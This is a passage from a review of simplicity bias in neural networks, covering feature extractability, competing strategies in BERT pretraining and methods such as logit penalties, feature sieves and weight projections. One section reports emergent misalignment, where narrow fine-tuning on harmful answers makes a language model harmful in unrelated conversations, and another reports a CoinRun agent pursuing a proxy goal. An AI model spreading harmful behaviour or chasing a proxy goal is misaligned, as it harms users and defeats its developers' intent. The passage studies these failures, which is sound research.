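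Extractability also matters when the training signal is a reward. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) applied Lovering and colleagues' measure to GPT-2 on tasks that control sentiment and toxicity. The feature pairs varied widely. In one pair, the spurious feature had a description length of 245 and the target feature 829. In another, the spurious feature had a description length of 851 and the target feature 249.

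Prompting is a less certain case. A model that picks up a task from examples in its prompt doesn't change its weights, so small residuals can't keep it from learning a feature as they can during training. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) notes that extractability does not carry over straightforwardly to this setting. It also found that adding simple explanations to the prompt could influence which feature the model used.

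### Competing strategies during pretraining

These fine-tuning experiments start from a finished language model. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, instead looked for competition while BERT was still learning to fill in missing words. Some of BERT's attention heads come to specialise in grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object. In the paper's runs, this specialisation appeared abruptly, at the start of a steep drop in the loss between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. Soon afterwards, the models began to score grammatical sentences higher than ungrammatical ones.

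The researchers tested whether the structure mattered by adding a loss term that either penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically linked words. The table gives averages over three runs after 100,000 steps. The grammar score is the share of sentence pairs in which the model scored the grammatical sentence higher, and the general language score covers a standard set of other tasks.

| Treatment of the structure | Loss on missing words | Grammar score | General language score |
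|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Chen and colleagues found that penalising the grammatical structure throughout training harmed the model's grammar, so its grammar depended on that structure. Penalising it only at the start produced a slightly lower loss than ordinary training. They interpret this as simplicity bias, in which an easy strategy takes over early and crowds out another useful one. When they suppressed the structure, the loss dropped suddenly at around 6,000 steps, which they attribute to an alternative strategy that depends less on how close words are to each other.

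The evidence that the two strategies compete is stronger than the evidence that simplicity decides which one wins. If the model learned the alternative strategy by step 6,000, before the grammatical structure normally appears, the order of learning would suggest that the alternative is simpler. Chen and colleagues themselves compare the alternative to treating a sentence as a bag of words. Yet they call the grammatical structure simple, partly because people can interpret it and partly because the dimension of the model's representations fell just before it appeared.

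The benefit of early suppression was also small. The researchers chose the 3,000-step version because it had the lowest test loss at 100,000 steps, and its advantage was no longer significant after longer training. Badly timed suppression had a larger effect. Models performed worst when the penalty ended during the transition to the alternative strategy, and after long suppression the grammatical structure never appeared as suddenly as usual.

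### Narrow fine-tuning and broad misalignment

Fine-tuning a large language model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues) notes that experts surveyed before the result was published found it highly unexpected. A model could fit the training data by giving harmful answers only on the training topic, or by giving them on every topic. The broader rule is simpler in one respect, because it doesn't depend on the topic.

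A small calculation shows how gradient descent could spread the behaviour. Let a model's logit for a harmful answer be

$$z=-4+b+cd,$$

where $b$ acts on every prompt and $d$ is a signal for the training topic, equal to 1 on that topic and 0 elsewhere. All the fine-tuning examples are on the topic, so $b$ and $c$ receive identical updates. To raise the logit from −4 to 4 on the topic, both grow to 4. On every other topic the logit is then 0, and the model gives a harmful answer half the time.

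The result depends on how strongly the model represents the topic. If the signal is 0.5, $b$ grows to 6.4 and the probability of a harmful answer elsewhere is about 92 per cent. If the signal is 2, $b$ grows to 1.6 and the probability is about 8 per cent. The rule has the same form in all three cases, so the cases differ in availability rather than complexity. A real language model is far more complicated than this.

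In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for narrower solutions. They found no strong runs that kept better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. This fits the idea that training favours broad solutions, but a failed search over schedules can't show that narrow ones are rare or more complex.

Their other results suggest that the model's earlier training matters. The model's activations on the test questions before the narrow fine-tuning predicted how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. Fine-tuning also moved the activations for training and test prompts in partly similar directions, as a shared component like $b$ would. But the misalignment varied across questions, so a single switch that acts equally on every prompt can't be the whole explanation.

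Emergent misalignment resembles simplicity bias and could be called that in a loose sense, but these results don't establish that the two have the same cause. As with the slabs, several rules fit the training data and training settles on one. But the slab and the linear coordinate both distinguish positive from negative examples, whereas the topic is the same in every fine-tuning example and so predicts nothing within the data. The results therefore show how far the model extends a behaviour rather than which of two predictive features it uses. Also, "be harmful everywhere" is a short rule only for a model that already represents harmful behaviour in general.

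### The agent that ran past the coin

A similar ambiguity arises in reinforcement learning, where a system (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gave the only reward, and in training the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the right end of the level.

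The agent does sometimes pick up a coin in its way. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels and a baseline agent in 55.50 per cent. The paper suggests that this small difference could come from the standard agent's skill at avoiding hazards, so it is not good evidence that the agent sought the coin.

Simplicity plausibly explains part of this. "Go right" and "go to the coin" earned the same reward in every training level, and going right doesn't require the agent to find the coin in the picture. As with the slabs, no error in training pushed the agent towards the more complicated rule. The effect of exceptions also fits this explanation. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent pursued the coin much more reliably when just 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022),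 spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

In a related maze game, the agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line. When then given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89 per cent of the time. This matches the tendency of image classifiers to rely on colour over shape.

But nobody measured the complexity of the two rules in CoinRun, and Langosco and colleagues say only that going right appears to be easier to learn. They also suggest that an agent may learn the wrong goal because it makes progress towards that goal more often. In CoinRun, an agent must move right throughout a level, whereas the coin matters only at the end. In another game, agents had to collect keys to open chests, but only the chests gave a reward. An agent trained with few keys and many chests later collected keys it didn't need.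 A key is not obviously simpler than a chest, but in training the agent had to collect one before every reward.

Simplicity also fails to explain why two parts of the CoinRun agent learned different things, though both neglected the coin. The actor, which chooses the moves, learned to go right. The critic, which estimates how much reward will follow, learned to give its highest values near the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers let the agent pass through that wall, the actor kept going right in all 114 cases, past the place the critic valued most.

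## Can training be changed so that the complex feature is used?

Changing the training procedure can make a network rely more on the complex feature, sometimes much more. Ordinary ensembles and adversarial training did not do this in experiments by Shah and colleagues, so later methods target particular causes of the bias. Most still need training examples where the simple feature fails, or some information about the setting where the network will be used.

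### Penalising large logits

Under cross-entropy, a network can keep lowering its loss by making its correct logits larger, and the simple feature alone is enough for that. Pezeshki and colleagues replace the usual penalty on the weights with a penalty on the logits, a method they call spectral decoupling. For a label $y=\pm1$ and a logit $f$, the loss on one example becomes

$$\log(1+e^{-yf})+\frac{\lambda}{2}f^2 .$$

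The derivative of the loss with respect to $yf$ is $-r+\lambda yf$, where $r=1/(1+e^{yf})$ is the residual. Training therefore moves $yf$ for every example towards the value at which the two terms cancel. With $\lambda=0.1$, that value is about 1.63, where the residual is still 0.16.

With a weight penalty, strengthening one feature can reduce the trained network's response to another. Pezeshki and colleagues show that in the kernel regime the logit penalty removes this dependence, because the feature strengths cancel out of the equations for the residuals.

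The penalty has much less effect when the simple feature already predicts every label equally well. In the worked example of gradient starvation, the penalty slows the growth of both weights by the same factor, so the relation $a_2=0.1\sqrt{a_1}$ still holds. Training stops when the logit reaches 1.63. At that point the second feature supplies about 4 per cent of the logit, compared with 2 per cent before. The kernel result doesn't help here, because two fully redundant features form a single direction.

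On the coloured digits, where colour usually misleads at test time, the penalty raised test accuracy from 23.7 to 68.4 per cent, not far below the result for grey images. The penalised network had still learned colour. On blank coloured images, both it and the ordinary network predicted from the colour and scored 9.4 per cent. The ordinary network was almost completely confident in these answers, but the penalised network was less confident, so the digit's shape could outweigh the colour when both were present.

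However, Pezeshki and colleagues tuned the method on the test environment, and they say that access to it cannot be assumed in general. Accuracy on the training data fell from 91.1 to 70.0 per cent, so someone with only that data would have had no reason to prefer the penalised network.

### Asking for equal margins

Puli and colleagues explain the success of the logit penalty differently. Here the margin is the score of the correct class, $m=yf$. In their linear model, ignoring noise, the margin is $a+c$ when the shortcut is right and $a-c$ when it is wrong, where $c$ is the shortcut's contribution. These margins are equal only when $c$ is zero, so a loss that favors equal margins discourages use of the shortcut.

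They propose several such losses, which they call margin control. Each falls as the margin grows towards a threshold and rises beyond it:

- The damped loss multiplies the margin by $1-\sigma(m/T)$ before applying cross-entropy, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $T$ sets the scale.
- The stitched loss is ordinary cross-entropy up to a margin $u$. Beyond that it mirrors itself, so a margin of $u+1$ costs as much as one of $u-1$.
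- Two further losses add a penalty on the size of the logit, either $\lambda\log(1+f^2)$ or $\lambda f^2$. The squared version is spectral decoupling.

The damped loss is lowest at a margin of about $1.28T$, where the damped margin reaches its maximum of $0.278T$. The paper mistakenly gives $0.278T$ as the margin at which the loss is lowest.

Puli and colleagues tested the losses on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. CivilComments is a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, in which mentions of demographic groups act as the shortcut. They compared the losses with Just Train Twice, which trains one network and then trains another with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, averaged over two runs. "Groups known" means that the researchers chose the training settings using validation examples labelled for the shortcut.

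| Method | CelebA, groups known | CelebA, groups unknown | Waterbirds, groups known | Waterbirds, groups unknown | CivilComments, groups known | CivilComments, groups unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.8 | 57.5 | 70.8 | 69.1 | 60.1 | 60.7 |
| Just Train Twice | 75.2 | 53.3 | 71.7 | 71.7 | 69.9 | 53.4 |
| Squared logit penalty | 81.4 | 70.3 | 80.5 | 78.7 | 69.9 | 67.8 |
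| Stitched loss | 81.1 | 76.7 | 75.9 | 74.5 | 67.8 | 66.0 |

The margin-control losses kept most of their advantage without group labels, but Just Train Twice did worse than ordinary training on two of the three datasets.

The gain depends heavily on how well one tunes the ordinary network used for comparison. Pezeshki and colleagues reported that a variant of the logit penalty raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 40.4 to 83.2 per cent, a gain of 43 points. In the table, the gain from the penalty with known groups is under 9 points, mainly because the ordinary network is much better. Puli and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate and weight decay could change the ordinary network's worst-group accuracy by more than 20 points. They suggest that large values of both stop the margins from growing, and so have a similar effect to margin control.

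These losses, like the theorem on equal margins, require some examples on which the shortcut fails. The theory also assumes that the core feature always predicts the label. Puli and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold for CivilComments, where some labels are ambiguous.

### Erasing what the early layers can already predict

The feature sieve tries to make room for the complex feature by removing the simple one from inside the network. Tiwari and Shenoy (2023), in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, assume that simple features are available in the early layers and then spread through the later ones. Their procedure is as follows:

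1. Attach a small auxiliary network to an intermediate layer of the main network.
2. Train the main network on the labels as usual. Train the auxiliary network to predict the same labels from the intermediate activations, without letting its gradients reach the main network. It can then only use features that are already there.
3. At regular intervals, freeze the auxiliary network and update only the main layers below it. The target for this update is an auxiliary prediction that gives every class the same probability, which means that the activations no longer reveal the label to the auxiliary network.
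4. Return to ordinary training, and repeat.

The position and depth of the auxiliary network determine how complicated a feature it can find and erase. Tiwari and Shenoy use accuracy on a validation set to choose both settings, along with the strength and frequency of the erasing step.

The sieve worked very well on a simple task in which every 0 was red and every 1 was green. When the validation images had random colours, it reached 99.5 per cent accuracy on test images with shuffled colours, compared with 57.0 per cent for ordinary training.

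On MNIST-CIFAR the evidence is much weaker. With the digits shuffled, the sieve reached 62.4 per cent accuracy (standard deviation 4.6 points) and ordinary training reached 58.1 per cent. A linear classifier on the raw vehicle pixels does better than either. When the photographs were shuffled instead, the sieve's accuracy was at chance, so it did stop the network from using the digits, but the network learned little about the complex feature.

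The sieve did better on BAR, a set of photographs of six human activities. Every training image shows its activity against a typical background, such as rock for climbing, while the test images have different backgrounds, such as ice. With validation images taken from the training data, accuracy was 35.3 per cent for ordinary training and 65.8 per cent for the sieve. Both networks started from ImageNet weights, so they may already have contained useful features for recognising the activities.

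### Making the output retain more features

A network can also have the complex feature in its hidden layers but make little use of it in the last one. In *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Addepalli, Nasery and colleagues (2022) address this by first training the last layer with a penalty that makes it possible to reconstruct the hidden features from the logits. They then freeze that layer and fine-tune the rest of the network, so that the hidden features adapt to an output that uses more of them.

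A small calculation shows why reconstruction can favour using both features. Suppose two activations are $h_1=y+\epsilon_1$ and $h_2=y+\epsilon_2$, with independent noise of variance 0.25. If the logit is $h_1$ alone, the best linear reconstruction of both activations from the logit has a total squared error of 0.45. If the logit is $h_1+h_2$, the error is 0.25. The advantage comes from the variation that noise creates within each class. Without noise, $h_1$ and $h_2$ would be identical on the training data, and either one would reconstruct both perfectly.

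Addepalli and colleagues report gains on synthetic and semi-synthetic data, and better results than earlier methods on DomainBed, a benchmark that tests image classifiers in settings absent from their training data. They argue that even when the hidden features are diverse, retraining the last layer from scratch still selects only a few of the simplest. *Mitigating SB in Deep Learning*, a set of slides on the work, adds that the penalty makes the network use all the features it has learned, even when it has stored some of them many times.

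Copies of this kind could explain why an ordinary last layer favours the simple feature. If nine activations carry the simple feature and one carries the complex one, the smallest weights that give a score of 1 are all equal, so the simple feature supplies 90 per cent of the score. But the reconstruction penalty on the last layer can only retain features that the earlier layers have computed, and on MNIST-CIFAR those features seem to contain little information about the photograph's class.

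### Training several models that must differ

Since independently trained networks tend to learn the same simple feature, another approach is to train a group of models and penalise them for being alike. In *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2022), Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues train many classifiers together on the features of a fixed, pretrained network, with a penalty that pushes them to use different directions. Tiwari and Shenoy list this method's accuracy on BAR as 64.4 per cent, close to the sieve's, though with a larger network. According to David Yunis's thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), this kind of method fails without the pretrained network.

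D-BAT and DivDis, both from 2022, use unlabelled examples from the new setting. D-BAT trains models one after another, and each must fit the training labels while disagreeing with the earlier models on the unlabelled examples. DivDis trains several output layers on a shared network and makes their predictions on these examples as independent as possible.

If the unlabelled set contains a 1 above a car, a combination that never occurs in training, a model that follows the digit classifies it as a truck. The next model can disagree by following the photograph and still fit the training data equally well. But if every unlabelled image pairs its digit and vehicle as in training, two models that both apply their features correctly will never disagree, and forcing them to disagree would make one of them worse.

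Someone must then choose among the models. If the shortcut is wrong on 5 per cent of held-out images from the training data, validation accuracy favours a model that uses a perfect core feature. If both features always match the label, every good model scores 100 per cent on those images, so the choice requires labels from the new setting, though perhaps very few. In the example, labelling the image of a 1 above a car would be enough to distinguish a model that uses only the digit from one that uses only the photograph. DivDis uses a small number of such labels to select which output layer to keep.

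### Blocking the directions used by earlier networks

Yunis looks for different features without a pretrained model or examples from the new setting. The method rests on the observation that, during training, a few singular values of each weight matrix grow much larger than the rest. Yunis treats the corresponding directions as the network's main features and prevents later networks from using them:

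1. Train a network normally until it converges.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition of each weight matrix $W$, and store the three input directions with the largest singular values as columns of a matrix $V$.
3. Give the network new random weights and train it again on the same data. At every step, replace the gradient by $\nabla W(I-VV^\top)$, and project the weights in the same way.
4. Add the new network's top three directions to $V$, and repeat.

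For any stored direction $v$, the projected weights satisfy $Wv=0$, so the layer no longer responds to that direction. For example, if a layer has two inputs and $v=(1,0)$, a gradient of $(3,1)$ becomes $(0,1)$ and the weight on the first input stays at zero. Training becomes impossible once the stored directions span a layer's whole input space.

Yunis ran up to 50 rounds on MNIST-CIFAR with a four-layer fully connected network, applying the projection to every layer except the last. To see which half of the image each network used, he swapped either the digits or the photographs between classes and left the labels unchanged.

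In the early rounds, the networks relied on the digits alone. The error was nearly 100 per cent after a digit swap, and swapping the photographs made no difference. In later rounds, the error after a digit swap fell below 50 per cent, while the error after a photograph swap rose to more than 70 per cent according to the text, or at least 60 per cent according to a figure caption. Either way, the photographs now influenced the networks more than the digits did. The networks in every round still fitted the training data almost perfectly, but the error on ordinary validation images rose.

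In the first round, the two strongest directions in the first layer were templates for the digits. In later rounds, the networks used finer and finer curves within the digits, and they began to use the photographs only when much of the digit signal was blocked. The method therefore had to remove many versions of the simple feature.

The structure of the projection mattered. When Yunis flattened each weight matrix into one long vector and projected off that vector instead, the networks did not learn the photographs, probably because it is easy to be perpendicular to a few vectors in so many dimensions. Networks trained repeatedly with Muon did not learn the photographs either.

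A probe gives weaker support than the swap test, which shows that the network's own output changed. Yunis joined the middle-layer activations of five networks and trained a linear classifier on them to tell cars from trucks. Its accuracy was 65.1 per cent for networks from early rounds and 69.3 per cent for networks from late rounds, with a standard deviation of 3.9 points for the late ones. The late-round figure is about what Shah and colleagues obtained from the raw pixels.

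### Larger image networks and language models

The projection method failed on a larger image task. Yunis trained ResNet-18 networks on ten classes of small ImageNet photographs, joined the features of ten networks, and tested how well a linear classifier could use them on CIFAR-100, a different set of photographs with 100 classes.

| Networks | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 (per cent) |
|---|---|
| One network, four times as wide | 25.1 |
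| Ten networks from different random starts | 29.8 |
| Ten networks from the projection method | 30.4 |
| Ten networks with a similarity penalty | 35.7 |

Yunis does not count the difference between 29.8 and 30.4 as an improvement. The likely problem is that perpendicular directions can carry the same information. Suppose a layer reads a feature from its first input, so its direction is $(1,0)$. After retraining, the previous layer can deliver the same feature through the second input. The new direction, $(0,1)$, is perpendicular to the old one, but the layer still uses the same feature. The projected networks were about as similar to each other as networks from different random starts, according to a measure that ignores such rearrangements.

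The method in the last row of the table uses that measure, called linear centred kernel alignment, to penalise each new network for resembling an earlier one. The measure compares which examples two networks represent as similar. The gain of almost six points over random starts is substantial and shows that the features transfer better to new classes. However, the experiment did not contain a known simple feature and a known complex one, so it can't show that the networks overcame a preference between them.

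Yunis tested the similarity penalty and other successors to the projection on language models, but not the projection itself. He trained groups of six small transformers on simple stories and measured their loss on Simple English Wikipedia. Models from different random starts had a loss of 7.68. Five versions of the similarity penalty gave 7.69 to 7.72. Rewarding different predictions, or giving more weight to words that earlier models predicted poorly or with low confidence, gave 7.65 to 7.69. The standard deviations were 0.01 to 0.05, and Yunis found no significant improvement.

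The similarity penalty failed even though it made the models' internal representations less alike. The gradients of their prediction loss stayed similar, and Yunis concludes that training reduced the penalty by rearranging the models' activations while leaving their predictions much the same.

### Why the training data cannot identify the intended feature

If two features always agree in the training data, even a method that reliably finds both cannot tell from that data which one to follow. Suppose one person wants a classifier for digits and another wants one for vehicles, but both supply the same MNIST-CIFAR images with the same labels. The training method receives identical data in both cases, so it has no basis for producing a digit classifier for one person and a vehicle classifier for the other.

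On an image whose digit and photograph point to different classes, any answer is right for exactly one of the two people. Over a set of such images, therefore,

$$\text{accuracy if the digit is intended}+\text{accuracy if the photograph is intended}=100\%.$$

A network that scores 90 per cent for one person must score 10 per cent for the other. No optimiser, penalty or architecture can raise both scores. A method can favour the complex feature, but this assumes the user wants that feature, and the method will do harm when the simple feature is the right one.

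With the feature sieve, the validation set determined which feature the network used. When Tiwari and Shenoy chose the sieve's settings using validation images with shuffled digits, the network stopped using the digits. When they used validation images with shuffled photographs, the network kept using the digits and scored 99.8 per cent with the photographs shuffled at test time. The training images were the same in both cases. On BAR, validation images from the new setting also helped ordinary training, raising its score from 35.3 to 51.9 per cent.

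If the shortcut does not perfectly predict the label, a network can learn the complex feature from the exceptions, the training examples where the shortcut is wrong. Fazla and Hashemi use these exceptions to train a second network that corrects a first, biased one. They add the second network's logits to the logarithms of the first network's probabilities. Suppose the first network gives its preferred class a probability of 0.95 and the second has learned nothing yet. The error in that probability is 0.05 where the shortcut is right and 0.95 where it is wrong, so the gradient on that class's logit is 19 times as large for an exception. Without exceptions, the second network would have almost nothing to learn.

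| Method | Where the extra information comes from |
|---|---|
| Logit penalty and margin control | Training examples on which the shortcut fails, and the assumption that the core feature is always right |
| Fazla and Hashemi's data selection | Training examples on which the shortcut fails |
| Feature sieve | The validation set, or the assumption that features easily read from early layers are unwanted |
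| Feature reconstruction | The assumption that the output should retain the features already in the hidden layers |
| D-BAT and DivDis | Unlabelled examples with new combinations of features, and a way to choose among the models |
| Yunis's projection | Whoever decides which round's network to keep |

Retraining the last layer belongs with these methods too, since it needs images in which the features are balanced.

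The limit applies to choosing a feature, not to learning it. Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate this with the example of a chess book whose best moves are marked by red arrows. In their view, learning to follow the arrows is a problem only if it means failing to learn chess. Models that had learned both would give different answers when an arrow pointed to a bad move, which could at least show that the new position is ambiguous. A person could then decide which answer to trust.

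### When to leave the bias in place

A preference for simple functions also helps networks predict well, so weakening it everywhere could do more harm than good. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney and colleagues searched for the activation function that best suited each task. On image classification, the best functions they found were nearly identical to ReLU and GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. The usual bias was therefore already close to the best that changing the activation function could produce for image classification.

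Activation functions that favour more complex functions did better on several other tasks, including tabular data, regression (predicting a number instead of a class), datasets with shortcuts, and algorithmic problems where networks often fit the training data long before they find the general rule. Tabular data, for example, can contain abrupt thresholds, which a preference for smooth functions makes harder to fit.

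Correcting the bias can also reduce accuracy on ordinary data. On CelebA, the logit penalty of Pezeshki and colleagues reduced average accuracy from 94.6 to 91.6 per cent but more than doubled accuracy on the worst group, blond men. That trade is worthwhile if accuracy on each group matters equally, but not if only the average matters. The loss is not inevitable, however. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, Tiwari and Shenoy's sieve raised ordinary validation accuracy from 90.8 to 97.8 per cent and accuracy on a harder set of photographs from 24.9 to 40.0 per cent.
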